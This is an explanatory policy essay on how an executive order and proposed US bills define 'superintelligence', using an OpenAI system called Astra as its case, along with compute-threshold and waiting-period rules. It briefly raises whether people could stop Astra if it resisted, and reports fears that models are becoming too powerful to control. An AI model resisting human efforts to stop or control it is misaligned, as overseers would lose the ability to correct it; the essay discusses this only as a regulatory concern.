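Astra easily meets the order's definition, because it makes decisions in pursuit of goals that people give it. Its results on ARC-AGI-3 don't help much in judging whether it meets the others. Astra usually needed fewer moves than the median person who completed a level, but to meet the statement's definition it would have to beat *all* humans, and at far more than one kind of game. The games also don't test whether people could stop Astra if it resisted. Common Dreams reports that some employees of AI companies fear their newest models are already becoming too powerful to control. If they are right, a model might meet Casar's test while falling well short of the statement's.

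If Congress passed the Sanders–Casar bill while Trump's order remained in force, and the bill's definition did not cover Astra, an official in the new department might have to write to OpenAI to confirm that Astra was lawful. The letter would call Astra "Super Intelligence" to comply with the order, and confirm that it was not superintelligence as the Act defines it. The official could obey both, because the order applies only as far as the law permits and the Act's own definition decides what the Act forbids. But the two terms would differ in writing only by a space and some capital letters, and they would sound the same when spoken.

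A company that sold Astra's services to the government would have a similar problem. If it used the official term in a bid, a competitor might quote the bid as an admission that the company was selling a banned product. The company could protect itself by stating that it used the term as the executive order defines it. Arnold & Porter advise companies to word bids and filings carefully, and suggest that they may want to keep the original terms when they cite existing laws and contracts. Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, warns privacy and compliance staff that the two vocabularies may refer to the same systems in some settings but not in all. Anyone searching a company's contracts for duties concerning AI will now have to search for both terms, then check what each contract means by them.

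### Rules that do not need the word

Lawmakers can regulate advanced systems without deciding whether any of them is superintelligent. The duties in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill mostly work this way. Developers would have to submit a system for government testing if they had trained it with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Astra very probably exceeds this figure. OpenAI trained it on more than 100,000 processors, and if each performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, they would pass the threshold in

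10²⁶ / (100,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 million seconds,

or about 29 days. Developers can make this calculation before training starts, which they cannot do with a test of ability. The drawback is that computation is only a rough guide to what a system can do. As methods improve, a model trained with less than 10²⁶ operations may outperform older ones that exceeded it.

Other proposals cover the use of AI to develop new models. Lau and colleagues report that Representative Lori Trahan is revising a bill, the FRONTIER Act, to require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Amodei's proposal of 30 November includes a possible waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor. Good expected machines to improve themselves once they were ultraintelligent, but these rules could apply to much weaker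 machines if they were used to develop new models.

An inspector could check from a company's records whether it had observed a waiting period, without comparing the model with people. But the law would still have to specify which models are powerful enough to trigger the wait, and how much human involvement counts as little. Such a rule also wouldn't satisfy people who want a ban. Common Dreams reports that AI safety experts think Amodei's plan would fail to stop the most dangerous advances, and a company could wait the 90 days and then build the machine that Sanders and Casar want to outlaw.
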